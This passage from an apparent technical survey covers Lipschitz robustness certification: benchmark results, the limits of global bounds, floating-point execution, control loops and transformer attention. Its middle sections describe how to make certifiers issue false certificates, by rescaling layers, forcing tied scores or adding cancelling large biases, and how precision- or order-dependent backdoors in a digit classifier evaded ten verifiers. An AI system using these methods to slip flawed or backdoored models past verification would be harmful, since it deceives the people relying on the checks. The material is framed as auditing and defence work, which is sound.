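On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes of small photographs, the median certified radius was 0.258 with cross-entropy, 0.275 with the earlier margin reward and 0.284 with logit annealing. On CIFAR-10, logit annealing raised the clean accuracy of the larger BRO network from 81.0% to 81.6% but lowered certified accuracy at radius 108/255 from 43.0% to 42.5%. On ImageNet, a large photograph collection with 1,000 classes, it raised both accuracies.

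### What constrained networks can represent

Huster, Chiang and Chadha (2018), in *Limitations of the Lipschitz constant as a defense against adversarial examples*, agreed that classifiers with strong Lipschitz guarantees exist. They saw the obstacle in the methods for computing the constant, which may rule out the very networks we want. The absolute value is the standard example. Its Lipschitz constant is 1, and a ReLU network can compute it as

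|x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x).

The network ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) computes |x|, and both of its layers have norm √2, so the product bound is 2. No network with one hidden layer of ReLUs can compute |x| on the whole line with a smaller product. For large positive x, only neurons with positive input weights contribute to the slope, so the products of their input and output weights must sum to 1. For large negative x, only neurons with negative input weights contribute, and their products must sum to −1. The absolute values of all these products therefore sum to at least 2, and by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality the product of the layer norms is also at least 2. If training limits this product to 1, the network can only represent functions that bend less sharply than |x|.

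One solution was to replace ReLU with GroupSort, which sorts its inputs within groups and is called MinMax when the groups are pairs. To compute |x|, the first layer maps x to (x, −x)/√2, GroupSort returns (|x|, −|x|)/√2, and the output weights (1, −1)/√2 give |x|. Both layers now have norm 1, so the product bound is 1, which is the exact Lipschitz constant of |x|. LipNeXt applies the absolute value to some of its channels, which can reproduce MinMax when combined with rotations.

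Anil, Lucas and Grosse proved in 2019 that GroupSort networks with constrained norms can approximate every Lipschitz function as closely as desired. Brau and colleagues note that the proof is for the ∞-norm and that extending it to the 2-norm is not immediate.

ReLU networks can also avoid the limitation if they have skip connections, as the SLL layer's −|x| shows. Brau and colleagues report that Murari, Furuya and Schönlieb proved in 2025 that 1-Lipschitz residual ReLU networks can approximate any 1-Lipschitz function on a closed and bounded region. The theorem covers functions with one output, and Brau and colleagues know of no such result for functions with several outputs, such as classifiers with many classes.

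### Whether a global constant costs accuracy

Leino and colleagues proved that high certified accuracy on a finite set of points does not require local constants, even though an exact global constant can be far above the slopes near the data. Suppose a two-class network f certifies every point of a finite set S at radius ε with local constants. Then some function g gives every point of S the same class as f and certifies all of them at radius ε with its global constant.

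Their proof constructs g:

1. Assign every input to the nearest point of S, and give it that point's class. The boundary then consists of inputs equally far from two points of different classes.
2. Let g(x) be the distance from x to this boundary divided by ε, with a plus sign for one class and a minus sign for the other.
3. The slope of g is 1/ε, because a distance never changes faster than the input moves.
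4. Points of S with different classes are more than 2ε apart, since their balls of radius ε cannot overlap. Every point of S is therefore more than ε from the boundary, so |g| > 1 there, and dividing by the constant 1/ε certifies a radius above ε.

For the running network, let S contain (3, −1) and (−3, −1), with scores 2.9 and −2.9. The product bound √6 certifies a radius of 1.18 at each point. The boundary in the construction is the line x1 = 0, so up to scaling, g(x1, x2) = x1. A single layer with norm 1 computes g, so its product bound is 1, which certifies a radius of 3 at both points.

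But g disagrees with the original network elsewhere. At (−1, 2) the original score is 1.1, which means class A, while g chooses class B. The theorem guarantees g's classes only on S, so on new inputs g may be no more accurate than copying the label of the nearest known point. Leino and colleagues acknowledge that training may not find such a function, and that the computed bound may be too loose even if it does. Their abstract states that a local bound does not improve the best achievable certified accuracy on a dataset, but this holds for unrestricted functions on a fixed set of points.

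Their experiments are better evidence that global bounds work in practice. On CIFAR-10 they certified 58.4% of test images at a radius of 36/255, compared with 51.3% for BCP, a method that trains with local bounds. Their best networks used MinMax activations, while BCP used ReLUs, but their ReLU networks also matched or beat BCP. Each training epoch took 7 seconds, compared with 48 for BCP. They still expect that a good local bound could help at run time, and *Certified Robustness via Dynamic Margin Maximization and Improved Lipschitz Regularization* lists its reliance on global constants as a limitation.

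### The product bound as a constraint

In March 2026, Kuang and colleagues argued that training with the plain product bound can produce better networks than using layers derived from semidefinite programs. They attribute the bound's looseness to specific causes that a different architecture can avoid. One cause is neurons that never turn on. For example, the network ReLU(−1000·ReLU(1000x)) always outputs 0, but its product bound is a million. Another cause is biases, which determine whether neurons reinforce or cancel each other but do not affect any layer's norm.

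Their activation replaces each value x by the pair (cos x, sin x). The slopes of the pair are −sin x and cos x, whose squares always add up to 1, so every small change passes through at full length. Biases also become unnecessary, because

sin(x + b) = sin b · cos x + cos b · sin x,

which turns a bias into two weights that the norm does measure. For example, sin(x) + sin(x + π) is always 0. Computed with two sine neurons and a bias, it has a product bound of 2. In the new form both output weights are 0, and so is the bound.

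Kuang and colleagues found that networks of this kind reached a lower cross-entropy than SLL and three similar designs at most of the Lipschitz limits they tested. A lower cross-entropy does not guarantee more certified images, so this result cannot be compared with the records below. A test by Lai and colleagues, which changed only the convolutional layers of a CIFAR-10 network, supports the argument more directly. The network certified 78.1% of images at a radius of 36/255 with layers whose product bound was only penalized in training, and 78.3% with BRO layers.

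### Certified accuracy in 2025 and 2026

The table gives results in percent for LipNeXt and for BRONet, which Lai and colleagues built from BRO layers and trained with logit annealing. The last three columns are certified accuracies at the given 2-norm radii.

| Dataset | Network | Parameters | Generated images | Clean | 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | BRONet | 68 million | No | 81.6 | 70.6 | 57.2 | 42.5 |
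| | LipNeXt | 256 million | No | 85.0 | 73.2 | 58.8 | 43.3 |
| | BRONet | 68 million | Yes | 87.2 | 78.3 | 67.4 | 54.5 |
| | LipNeXt | 512 million | Yes | 92.7 | 81.7 | 68.6 | 55.8 |
| CIFAR-100 | BRONet | 68 million | No | 54.3 | 40.2 | 29.1 | 20.3 |
| | LipNeXt | 256 million | No | 57.4 | 44.1 | 31.9 | 22.2 |
| | BRONet | 68 million | Yes | 61.6 | 49.1 | 37.7 | 27.2 |
| | LipNeXt | 512 million | Yes | 63.6 | 55.2 | 39.2 | 28.3 |
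| Tiny-ImageNet | BRONet | 75 million | No | 41.2 | 29.0 | 19.0 | 12.1 |
| | LipNeXt | 256 million | No | 45.5 | 35.0 | 25.9 | 18.0 |
| ImageNet | BRONet | 86 million | No | 49.3 | 37.6 | 27.9 | 19.6 |
| | BRONet | 86 million | Yes | 52.3 | 40.7 | 30.3 | 21.6 |
| | LipNeXt | 2 billion | No | 57.0 | 41.2 | – | – |

In 2021, the highest certified accuracy that Leino and colleagues listed for CIFAR-10 at radius 36/255 was 59.1%, for a network with Cayley layers. LipNeXt has since reached 81.7%. The radius is small, equivalent to changing one colour value by 36 of its 255 levels or all 3,072 values by about 0.65 of a level each. A network that outputs ⊥ wherever it cannot certify 36/255 is globally robust at 72/255, by the midpoint argument for abstaining classifiers.

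LipNeXt's lead comes partly from its size. Hu and colleagues also trained a version with 64 million parameters, close to BRONet's 68 million. On CIFAR-10 without generated images, its certified accuracy was 71.2% at radius 36/255, compared with BRONet's 70.6%, and 45.9% at 108/255, compared with 42.5%. On ImageNet, the two-billion-parameter LipNeXt is only half a percentage point ahead of an 86-million-parameter BRONet trained with generated images. Neither LipNeXt nor BRONet has the highest certified accuracy at every radius. At 108/255 on CIFAR-10 without generated images, an older design, AOL, reached 49.0%, but its clean accuracy was only 71.6%.

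Training for a larger radius greatly reduces clean accuracy. Hu and colleagues trained a separate ImageNet model for radius 1, which classified 41.0% of unperturbed images correctly, compared with 57.0% for the model trained for 36/255. It certified 22.4% of images at radius 1, where the previous figure was 14.2%, from a network with 51 million parameters.

Width helped more than depth in LipNeXt's scaling tests, which used 400 of the ImageNet classes and radius 1. Quadrupling the width, which multiplies the number of parameters by 16, raised certified accuracy from 22.9% to 30.0%. Doubling the depth from 64 to 128 layers barely changed it, from 26.9% to 26.8%. An epoch took 8.9 minutes for the one-billion-parameter LipNeXt on eight H100 processors and 10.5 minutes for the much smaller BRONet.

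Randomized smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of an image and takes a vote, certified 64.2% of CIFAR-10 images at a radius of 36/255, compared with 58.4% for Leino and colleagues' network. But smoothing's certificates hold only with high probability, and it took over ten hours to process the test set, while their network took under half a second.

### The effect of generated images

Much of the recent progress comes from training on synthetic images made by diffusion models. Adding four million of them raised BRONet's certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 7.7 points at a radius of 36/255 and by 12 points at 108/255. One million images added 8.9 points at 36/255 on CIFAR-100, while two million added only 3.1 on ImageNet. The choice of layer matters less. When Lai and colleagues compared seven kinds of layer with the same loss and generated data, certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 36/255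 ranged only from 76.4% to 78.3%.

Large networks overfit small datasets, so they need the extra generated images. On CIFAR-10 without generated data, enlarging LipNeXt from 64 to 256 million parameters raised clean accuracy from 81.5% to 85.0% but lowered certified accuracy at 108/255 from 45.9% to 43.3%.

The gains will probably shrink as the datasets grow. Brau and colleagues cite a measurement by Prach and Lampert (2025) on CIFAR-10, in which each doubling of the training set added about 5% to certified accuracy. Adding four million images to CIFAR-10's 50,000 is more than six doublings. At that rate, BRONet should have gained about 30 points at 36/255, four times its actual gain.

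Brau and colleagues also quote a record of 74% for accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10, set by a network trained on 300 million generated images. They do not give the norm or radius of the attacks, so the figure cannot be compared with the certified ones. The team that set the record estimated that reaching their predicted ceiling of about 90% would take about 10^30 arithmetic operations, a billion times as many as they had used.

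## Checking that the certificate holds for the deployed program

The bounds in the previous sections are proved for networks that compute with real numbers, but a deployed network computes in floating point, which rounds the result of almost every operation. A separate program, the certifier, calculates the Lipschitz bound and compares it with the margin. A fault in either program can produce a false certificate, even if the proof is correct.

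### Three faults in an existing certifier

*A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (Tobler, Syeda and Murray, 2025) examines the program that Leino and colleagues released for their abstaining classifiers. The paper identifies three ways to make this program certify inputs that are not robust.

The most damaging fault is in the calculation of layer norms. When power iteration divides a vector by its length, the program first adds 10^−9 to the length to avoid dividing by zero. This makes the resulting vector too short when a layer's weights are small. If a layer has the single weight 10^−5, one step turns a vector of length 1 into one of length 10^−10. Dividing by 10^−10 + 10^−9 then gives a length of about 0.09 instead of 1. For this layer, the program returned a norm of 0.0000094, below the true value of 0.00001.

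To exploit the fault, Tobler and colleagues trained an ordinary digit classifier with 98.45% accuracy, then repeatedly halved the weights of its second-to-last layer and doubled those of its last. This rescaling leaves a ReLU network's output unchanged, but it eventually made the program's Lipschitz bounds far too small. The program reported that 98.42% of the 10,000 MNIST test images were correctly classified and certified at radius 1.58. Tobler and colleagues found adversarial examples within that radius for 8,682 of the certified images, so at most 13.2% of the test images can actually be robust.

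The second fault is that, when classes tie for the top score, the program leaves all of them out of the calculation of ⊥'s score, instead of only the predicted class. If all scores are equal, no class remains and the program certifies the input at any radius, although the input lies on a decision boundary. An attacker who knows the weights can find such an input by gradient descent. Tobler and colleagues did this for networks that classify digits, clothing and small photographs.

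The third fault is due to rounding. For weights of about 10^−38, near the smallest numbers that the usual 32-bit format represents at full precision, the program computes a Lipschitz bound of 0 and certifies everything.

Tobler and colleagues consider the program good enough for training, where a slightly wrong bound does little harm, but not for certifying a network in a safety-critical system.

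### The certifier verified in Dafny

They wrote a replacement in Dafny, a programming language with a verifier that checks code against a written specification. The program first computes a Lipschitz bound for the difference between each pair of scores, then uses these bounds to certify individual outputs. Dafny's verifier proved three properties of the code:

- The computed norm of a layer is never below the true norm.
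- The bound for each pair of scores holds for all pairs of inputs.
- If the program certifies an output at radius ε, every input within ε of the original gets the same class.

The program bounds the norms by Gram iteration, which approaches them from above. It uses exact fractions to avoid rounding errors, but the fractions would soon become too long to handle, so after each step it truncates every matrix entry to 16 decimal places and adds a bound on the norm of the part it cut off. For square roots it uses Heron's method, which replaces an estimate r of √x with the average of r and x/r. This average is never below √x, so the program can stop after any step with an upper bound.

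Tobler and colleagues entered the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality and two standard facts about matrix norms as axioms, so Dafny did not check them. A user must also trust Dafny and confirm that the specification describes the deployed network. The specification covers only fully connected ReLU networks without biases and models them in real arithmetic.

Computing the bounds took 17 minutes for a digit classifier with eight hidden layers of 128 neurons and 19 hours for a photograph classifier with 3,072 inputs. Certifying an output then took about 8 milliseconds. The verified program certified 95.74% of the digit images at radius 0.3, and Leino and colleagues' program certified 95.76%, so using the verified program barely reduced the share of images certified on an ordinary robust network.

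### Repairing an approximate SDP solution

Like the eigenvalue-penalty methods, general SDP solvers can return a solution that slightly violates the constraints. The best solution lies on the edge of the permitted set, where the LipSDP matrix has an eigenvalue of exactly zero, so even an error within the solver's tolerance can make the reported bound too small.

Suppose a solver with a coarse tolerance returns ρ = 4.99 and multipliers of 2.49, 2.49 and 4.98 for the running network. This gives a bound of √4.99 ≈ 2.2338, which is false for the version with biases of +1 because its Lipschitz constant is √5 ≈ 2.2361.

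Instead of adding a correction for the violation, as with the penalty methods, we can keep the multipliers and recompute ρ. For a network with one hidden layer, the matrix 2T − W2ᵀW2 must be positive definite, and ρ must be at least the largest eigenvalue of

W1ᵀT(2T − W2ᵀW2)⁻¹TW1.

Here this eigenvalue is about 5.00008. We round it up to 5.0001 and get the valid bound L ≤ 2.2361. The repair raises the bound only slightly because ρ changes very slowly near the best multipliers. For deeper networks, the layer-by-layer recursion of ECLipsE can recompute the bound from the multipliers in the same way.

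Rounding errors must not change the result of the check itself. We can convert the entries of the full LipSDP matrix to fractions and apply Gaussian elimination. The matrix is positive definite if every pivot is positive. Exact arithmetic is too slow for large matrices, which need a floating-point factorization with a proven bound on its error.

### Rounding when the network runs

A correct bound can still lead to a false certificate, because a network running in floating point has no Lipschitz constant. Its output changes in small steps, and two inputs on either side of a step can be as close as the number format allows.

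The steps can be large. Suppose we add 1,000,000 to the score of the running network and then subtract it again. In exact arithmetic this has no effect. In 32-bit floating point (float32), numbers near 1,000,000 are 0.0625 apart, so the score is rounded to a multiple of 0.0625. At (0, 0.035) the score should be 0.035 but comes out as 0.0625, which gives class A. The exact constant √2 certifies a radius of 0.035/√2 ≈ 0.025 around this point, but at (0, 0.03), which is 0.005 away, the score comes out as 0, which gives class B.

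*Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) applies the same trick to real classifiers. Murray added a bias of 1,000,000 to every neuron in the last hidden layer of a digit network and cancelled it in the output layer. Accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%, and the Dafny certifier still certified 9,549 test images at radius 0.3. For 24 of them, Murray found another image within that radius that the network classified differently. Similar changes to a clothing classifier and a photograph classifier produced 204 and 370 false certificates, respectively.

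Without such tampering, the danger is much smaller. Murray's search found false certificates for the original float32 networks only at radii between about 0.00000004 and 0.000002, and none for test images at the usual radii. But the search could have missed some, and a certifier that ignores rounding cannot distinguish the original networks from the altered ones.

Murray therefore subtracts a bound on the rounding error from the margin. An input x is certified at radius ε if, for every rival class,

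margin(x) − L·ε − E_x − E_ball > 0,

where L bounds the Lipschitz constant of the difference between the two scores. E_x bounds the difference between the computed and exact margins at x, and E_ball does the same for every input within ε of x.

To calculate these terms, the method follows the error through the layers. If D is a bound on the error entering a layer with weights W, the error leaving it is at most about

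‖W‖·D + (n + 1)·u·‖|W|‖·r,

leaving out small terms for biases and very small numbers. Here n is the number of inputs to the layer, r bounds the length of the layer's input, and u is the largest relative error of one operation, 2^−24 for float32. The matrix |W| contains the absolute values of the weights, because rounding errors need not cancel when the weights do. The method also checks that no number becomes too large for the format.

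Before deployment, an engineer can reduce the loss by running the network on the same input in float64, a more precise 64-bit format. This replaces part of the worst-case error with a measurement. The table shows the percentage of test inputs that Murray's networks classified correctly and that the certifier proved robust.

| Dataset and radius | Ignoring rounding | Worst-case rounding | With float64 measurements |
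|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | 95.40 | 95.17 | 95.31 |
| Fashion MNIST, 0.25 | 79.54 | 78.47 | 79.08 |
| CIFAR-10, 0.141 | 35.95 | 16.96 | 27.52 |
| HIGGS (particle physics), 0.1 | 62.69 | 59.13 | 61.97 |
| EMNIST, 62 classes of characters, 0.3 | 75.37 | 74.54 | 75.01 |

The large loss on CIFAR-10 comes from the task rather than the size of the network, since the EMNIST network in the last row has the same hidden layers but loses less than one percentage point. Rounding error grows with the length of the input, and L·ε grows with the radius. An average CIFAR-10 input is 207 times as long as the certified radius, compared with 35 times for EMNIST.

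The method certifies nothing in the 16-bit format float16. With 3,072 inputs, n·u is 1.5, so the worst-case rounding error can exceed the values themselves.

Murray also sped up the norm calculation by running the matrix products of Gram iteration in float64 and adding a proven bound on their rounding error. Calculating the photograph classifier's norms then took 19.5 seconds instead of 19 hours, and the results agreed with the exact calculation to about ten digits.

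Murray's theorems have proofs checked by the proof assistant Rocq, but the certifier is a separate Python program of about 2,000 lines that has only been tested and reviewed, not proved correct. Murray discloses that generative AI helped write both the proofs and the program, though Rocq checks the proofs regardless of who wrote them. The method covers fully connected networks and does not yet account for rounding in smooth activations or residual connections.

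### Hardware, precision and the order of additions

The same weights can give different results on different computers, because rounding depends on the order of operations. In float32, 2^24 + 1 − 2^24 equals 0 if the computer works from left to right, because 2^24 + 1 rounds to 2^24, but it equals 1 if the computer subtracts first. In float64, the result is 1 in either order.

Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, built neurons that use such sums to detect the environment in which a network is running. They connected these neurons to a digit classifier so that it gives wrong answers in some environments. One version was 98.11% accurate in 64-bit precision and 0.11% accurate in 32-bit precision. Another, running on a graphics processor with the PyTorch library, was 0.11% accurate when it processed one image at a time and 98.11% accurate when it processed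 ten.

Szász and colleagues then tested ten configurations of well-known verifiers on the first 100 MNIST test images. All ten missed the backdoor that depends on precision and the hardest of the three backdoors that depend on the order of additions. The failure on precision is the stronger evidence because that backdoor did change the network's answers, while the other did not activate in any of the eight environments tested.

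These verifiers prove local robustness, but a Lipschitz certifier that assumes real arithmetic has the same weakness. Szász and colleagues suggest fixing the environment completely, so that a verifier can follow the exact order and precision of every operation. Murray's error bound could also help, because in theory it holds for any order of additions. But the machine-checked proof covers only one order, and the theory excludes fused operations and reduced-precision accelerators.

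Whether the certificate holds also depends on details of the software. In tests, Murray found that TensorFlow, a common library for running networks, replaced extremely small float32 numbers with zero, which the machine-checked theory does not allow. A proof on paper covers this case by using larger error terms, but it has not yet been machine-checked.

### Stored weights and preprocessing

Engineers often convert weights to a shorter format before deployment, which can increase a layer's norm. For example, the rotation matrix from the Cayley example has entries of 0.6 and 0.8, up to sign. In bfloat16, a 16-bit format common in machine learning, these become about 0.6016 and 0.8008, and the matrix's norm rises from 1 to 1.0016. Over 20 such layers the product is 1.03, so a certificate computed with a bound of 1 overstates every radius by 3%. This matters most for designs like LipNeXt, whose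 certificates rely on the matrices being exactly orthogonal. Computing the norms from the weights that the deployed program loads avoids the error.

A radius measured after preprocessing can differ from the radius in the original input. Many systems subtract the mean from each input feature and divide by its standard deviation. Murray's radius of 0.1 for the particle-physics data applies to these standardized features. If an image system divides pixel values by 0.25, a radius of 0.4 after preprocessing is only 0.1 in the original pixel values. In general, dividing the radius by the Lipschitz constant of the preprocessing gives a radius that holds for the original input.

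A certificate for the network does not extend to the raw input if the preprocessing has jumps. Rounding a camera signal to 256 levels can move two almost identical signals one level apart in every pixel value. For a small colour photograph with 3,072 values, this is a distance of √3,072/255 ≈ 0.217, which exceeds the usual test radius of 0.141. A certificate at that radius covers changes to the digital image, but not changes in the light that reaches the camera.

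### A checklist for an auditor

1. **Identify the claim.** Obtain the exact weights, the preprocessing code, the norm, the input domain and the units of the radius. Check that the claim concerns the deployed network, including any option to abstain.
2. **Recompute the bound from the stored weights.** Reject any layer norm that comes from power iteration alone. Use Gram iteration with its rounding error included.
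3. **For an SDP bound, ask for the multipliers.** Check that none are negative and that T is diagonal, then recompute ρ and verify the matrix without relying on rounded eigenvalues.
4. **Rescale two layers.** Halve the weights and biases of one hidden layer and double the weights of the next, several times. The product bound should not fall.
5. **Test ties.** Give the certifier an output whose scores are all equal. It should refuse to certify it at any radius.
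6. **Try to refute the certificate.** Search for slopes above the bound and for adversarial examples within certified radii, using the deployed program. One confirmed counterexample is enough to reject the claim, but an unsuccessful search does not prove it.
7. **Compare the margins with the rounding error.** Look for very large biases that cancel in a later layer. If the certifier has no term for rounding, its certificates apply only to the network in exact arithmetic.
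8. **Vary the environment.** Run the same inputs on every processor, library version, precision and batch size that the system may use, and investigate any change of class.
9. **List what remains unproved.** This includes axioms, compilers, unverified code and any operation that the specification leaves out.

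## What a global certificate can and cannot show about AI safety

A certificate that passes every check on the auditor's list proves that the output never changes by more than L times the change in the input, anywhere in the domain. This bound does not depend on which inputs are likely, so it also covers inputs that an attacker chooses. But it only limits how much the network's outputs differ from one another. A safety claim also requires that the norm measures the disturbances that will really occur, that the predictions are right to begin with, and that L is small enough to rule something out.

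### What the bound leaves open

A certificate doesn't show whether the network's answer is correct. If we multiply the network's score by −1, every input with a nonzero score changes class but keeps its certified radius. Brau and colleagues point out that certifying correctness would require knowing the true answer when the network runs, and that no current method is close to doing this. Certified robust accuracy uses true answers, but only for a test set, so it is an estimate for similar inputs rather than a global guarantee.

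The norm of a change can also be a poor measure of how much the change matters. Suppose a digit image has a white vertical stroke, 20 pixels high and one pixel wide, on a black background. Shifting the stroke sideways by one pixel changes 40 pixels by 1, a distance of √40 ≈ 6.3 in the 2-norm. This is four times the largest radius in the digit experiments, although a person would hardly notice the shift. In a medical scan, however, a faint spot of nine pixels that differ from their surroundings by 0.04 has a 2-norm of only 0.12. A classifier with a certified radius of 0.141 at that scan must return the same class with and without the spot, even if the spot is a tumour.

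Finally, a valid bound may be too loose to rule anything out. If a controller's output always lies between −1 and 1, two outputs can never differ by more than 2. With L = 200 and a sensor error of 0.01, the Lipschitz bound on the change is also 2.

### Feedback loops

These premises are easiest to meet in control engineering, where the disturbances have physical units and the engineer has equations for the rest of the system. A Lipschitz bound on the network can then be one step in a proof about the whole control loop.

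For example, let the state of a machine be x = (x1, x2), and let the running network f act on its first coordinate:

x1 ← 0.5·x1 + b·f(x1, x2), x2 ← 0.5·x2.

Start the machine from two different states and follow the distance between them. Without the network, the distance halves at every step. The network can add at most b·L times the old distance, so the new distance is at most 0.5 + bL times the old one. If this factor is below 1, the two runs converge. We can rewrite the condition as

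2b · L < 1.

Here 2b is the largest factor by which the machine, without the network, amplifies a signal over time, and L is the largest factor by which the network amplifies one. The small-gain condition requires 2bL to be below 1, so that a disturbance shrinks each time it goes around the loop.

| Lipschitz bound used | Value | Proves convergence for b below |
|---|---|---|
| Product of layer norms | 2.449 | 0.204 |
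| LipSDP | 2.236 | 0.224 |
| Exact constant | 1.414 | 0.354 |
| True limit | | 0.5 |

A tighter Lipschitz bound certifies stronger feedback, but even the exact constant doesn't certify feedback all the way up to the true limit. The difference in x2 between the two runs shrinks to zero whatever the network does, so only the network's slope in x1 matters in the long run, and that slope is at most 1. The small-gain condition doesn't account for this because it describes the network only by its Lipschitz constant.

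We can recover most of the loss by measuring distance differently. If changes in x2 count ten times as much as changes in x1, the network's steepest slope is √(1 + 0.01) ≈ 1.005 and the condition holds for b up to 0.497. Wang and colleagues search for such weightings automatically. Their method replaces the single number with matrices that describe how the network and the machine interact, and uses a scalable Lipschitz method such as ECLipsE for most of the layers. The small-gain condition is the special case where all directions have equal weight.

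One test of the method simulated a spacecraft docking with another. A standard linear controller steers the 12-kilogram craft, and a network with two hidden layers of 256 neurons adds a correction. The actual thrust may be up to 5% above or below the commanded thrust. The certificate bounds the gain from thrust disturbances to changes in position and velocity, summed over the whole flight. The best small-gain proof gave a bound of 1.79, the new method gave 1.23, and a semidefinite program for the complete loop gave 1.15. The semidefinite program ran out of memory on other test networks with 80 layers of 50 neurons, while versions of the new method handled 5,000 layers.

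Wang and colleagues write the Lipschitz bound as √L, so their L is the square of the constant. For the network in the running example, the product bound is 2.449, so the formula needs L = 6. Entering 2.449 instead would imply a constant of only 1.565 and could certify an unstable loop as stable.

The proof shows that any two runs approach each other if there is no outside disturbance. Wang and colleagues also prove that the runs need not settle at a single point. One example is the rule x ← 0.5·x + 1 at even steps and x ← 0.5·x − 1 at odd steps. The distance between two runs halves at each step, but every run ends up alternating between −2/3 and 2/3. For the spacecraft, we would need to show separately that the common path leads to the docking port and doesn't hit anything on the way.

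### A decoder for images sent by radio

A less direct example comes from a learned communication system, a pair of networks that turn an image into radio symbols and back. In *Neural Network Verification for Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding*, Le, Duong and colleagues (2026) tried to bound how much noise on the radio link can damage the image. For the largest decoder, with 143,400 parameters, the certified bound on the average error per pixel was above 1, which is uninformative because pixel values lie between 0 and 1.

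They then retrained the decoder with a penalty on its product bound, adapting the method of Leino and colleagues. The bound fell from 215.6 to 25.5, and the certified error at the lowest noise level tested fell to 0.08. But image quality fell by 2.01 decibels, which means about 59% more mean squared error. Retraining the smallest decoder also reduced image quality and lowered its bound from 41.9 to 6.5, but its certified error at the lowest noise level stayed at about 0.10.

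The final certificate comes from bound propagation, which calculates ranges for the decoder's neurons over one region of received signals. At the lowest noise level, this gives a limit of 0.08 on the root-mean-square error added by the noise. The formulas of Le and colleagues give a much looser limit of about 0.70 from the Lipschitz constant of 25.5. Training for a small global constant still helped, because it made the regional calculation tight enough to be useful. Le and colleagues estimate the constant with ten steps of power iteration, so it may be slightly too low, but that wouldn't invalidate the certificate, which doesn't depend on the constant.

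The number of cases a verifier can certify depends on the shape of the input region as well as on the network. If a receiver's estimate of the radio wave's phase is wrong, all 256 symbols rotate by the same angle. When the verifier allowed the symbols to rotate independently, it certified 19 of 350 test cases for phase errors of up to 10 degrees. Describing the rotation by one pair of numbers shared by all the symbols raised this to 192 with the same trained decoder.

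Le and colleagues also sent ten images 30 times each between two real radios. The worst error was 0.082, below the largest certified bound of 0.128. This is encouraging, but the guarantee holds only while the noise stays inside the region. In their example, the region extends three standard deviations, which covers 99.7% of the noise in each of the 512 received numbers. If the noise is independent across these numbers, all 512 stay within that limit in only about a quarter of transmissions. In the rest, the error may still be small, but the certificate does not guarantee it.

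### Why attention has no global constant

The first obstacle to certifying large language models is that they are transformers, which may have no global Lipschitz bound. A transformer processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or parts of words, each represented by a vector. Its attention layers replace each vector with a weighted average of all the vectors in the sequence, usually after applying a linear map to them. The weights depend on dot products between the vectors, so the input determines both the values being averaged and their weights.

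Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih (2020), in *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention*, proved that this operation has no finite Lipschitz constant in any p-norm. Three tokens with one number each are enough to see why. Let the tokens be x, c and −c. Each weight is proportional to the exponential of a product of two tokens, so the new value of the first token is

f(x) = (x·e^(x²) + c·e^(cx) − c·e^(−cx)) / (e^(x²) + e^(cx) + e^(−cx)).

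At x = 0 all three weights are equal and the average is 0. For x close to 0, the numerator is about x + 2c²x and the denominator is about 3, so the slope at 0 is

(1 + 2c²)/3.

This slope is 1 for c = 1, 67 for c = 10 and 6,667 for c = 100. Since c can be as large as we like, no number L bounds the slope everywhere. With c = 10, moving the first token from 0 to 0.1 moves its new value from 0 to about 5.8, because the change shifts most of the weight to the token at 10. Kim and colleagues show that in the general case, too, the average can move faster when the other tokens are more spread out. Adding biases doesn't make the slope bounded.

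Limiting the size of the input vectors makes attention's Lipschitz constant finite. *How Smooth Is Attention?* (Castin, Ablin and Peyré, 2023) proves that on any bounded set of inputs, the constant grows at most like √n for a sequence of n tokens, so four times as many tokens can double it. This rate can't be improved for reasonable sequence lengths, but for very long sequences the paper gives another bound that doesn't depend on n.

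*Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* (2025) argues that requiring bounded inputs is not a significant limitation in practice, because a real model has a finite input space. Bounded inputs ensure that the Lipschitz constant exists, but a certificate also needs the constant to be small. In the three-token example, limiting the tokens to the range from −100 to 100 still allows a slope of 6,667 in a single layer.

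The alternative is to change the attention formula. Kim and colleagues replace each dot product with minus the squared distance between the two vectors, so that distant tokens receive almost no weight. In the example, the slope at x = 0 becomes

(1 + 4c²·e^(−c²)) / (1 + 2e^(−c²)),

which is 1.42 for c = 1 and almost exactly 1 for c = 10. Their layer has a finite constant on the whole input space if it uses the same weight matrix for both vectors in each comparison. The proven bound still grows with the length of the sequence, roughly like log n in the ∞-norm and √n·log n in the 2-norm.

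### Transformers trained with enforced bounds

Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025), in *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, trained complete language models with a finite bound. They removed layer normalization, divided the dot products in attention by a larger number than usual, and replaced each residual block x + φ(x) with the weighted average

((N − 1)/N)·x + (1/N)·φ(x),

where N is the number of layers. If every φ is 1-Lipschitz, so is the average, and the bound no longer doubles with each block. After every training step, they also reduced any weight matrix whose norm exceeded a chosen limit. This worked best with Muon, an optimizer whose steps have a known maximum size, so that a cap on the weights can provably hold throughout training.

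The models in the table have about 145 million parameters, about as many as the smallest GPT-2 of 2019. Accuracy is the share of tokens in internet text that a model predicts correctly from the preceding text.

| Model | Limit on weight norms | Lipschitz bound | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bounded | 1 | 10 | 21.2% |
| LipsFormer, an earlier design | None | 10^130 | 30.1% |
| Bounded | 8 | 10^110 | 36.5% |
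| Bounded, trained on four times as much text | 16 | 10^264 | 39.5% |
| Ordinary transformer | None | None | 39.4% |

Matching the ordinary model therefore took four times as much training text and left a bound with no practical meaning. Dividing a margin of 10 by the bound of 10^264 gives a radius of 10^−263, far below the smallest positive number in 32-bit floating point, which is about 10^−45. The bound is so large because the sensitivity of attention depends on the size of its inputs. Once weight norms exceed 1, these inputs can grow from layer to layer, and the bounds of the layers multiply.

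Newhouse and colleagues suspect that their Lipschitz bound of 10^264 is very loose. In a batch of 393,000 tokens, the largest activation in their model was 160, compared with 148,480 in the ordinary transformer. But small activations don't prove that the model's slopes are small. Newhouse and colleagues also report no lower bound based on slopes the model actually reaches, which would limit how loose 10^264 could be.

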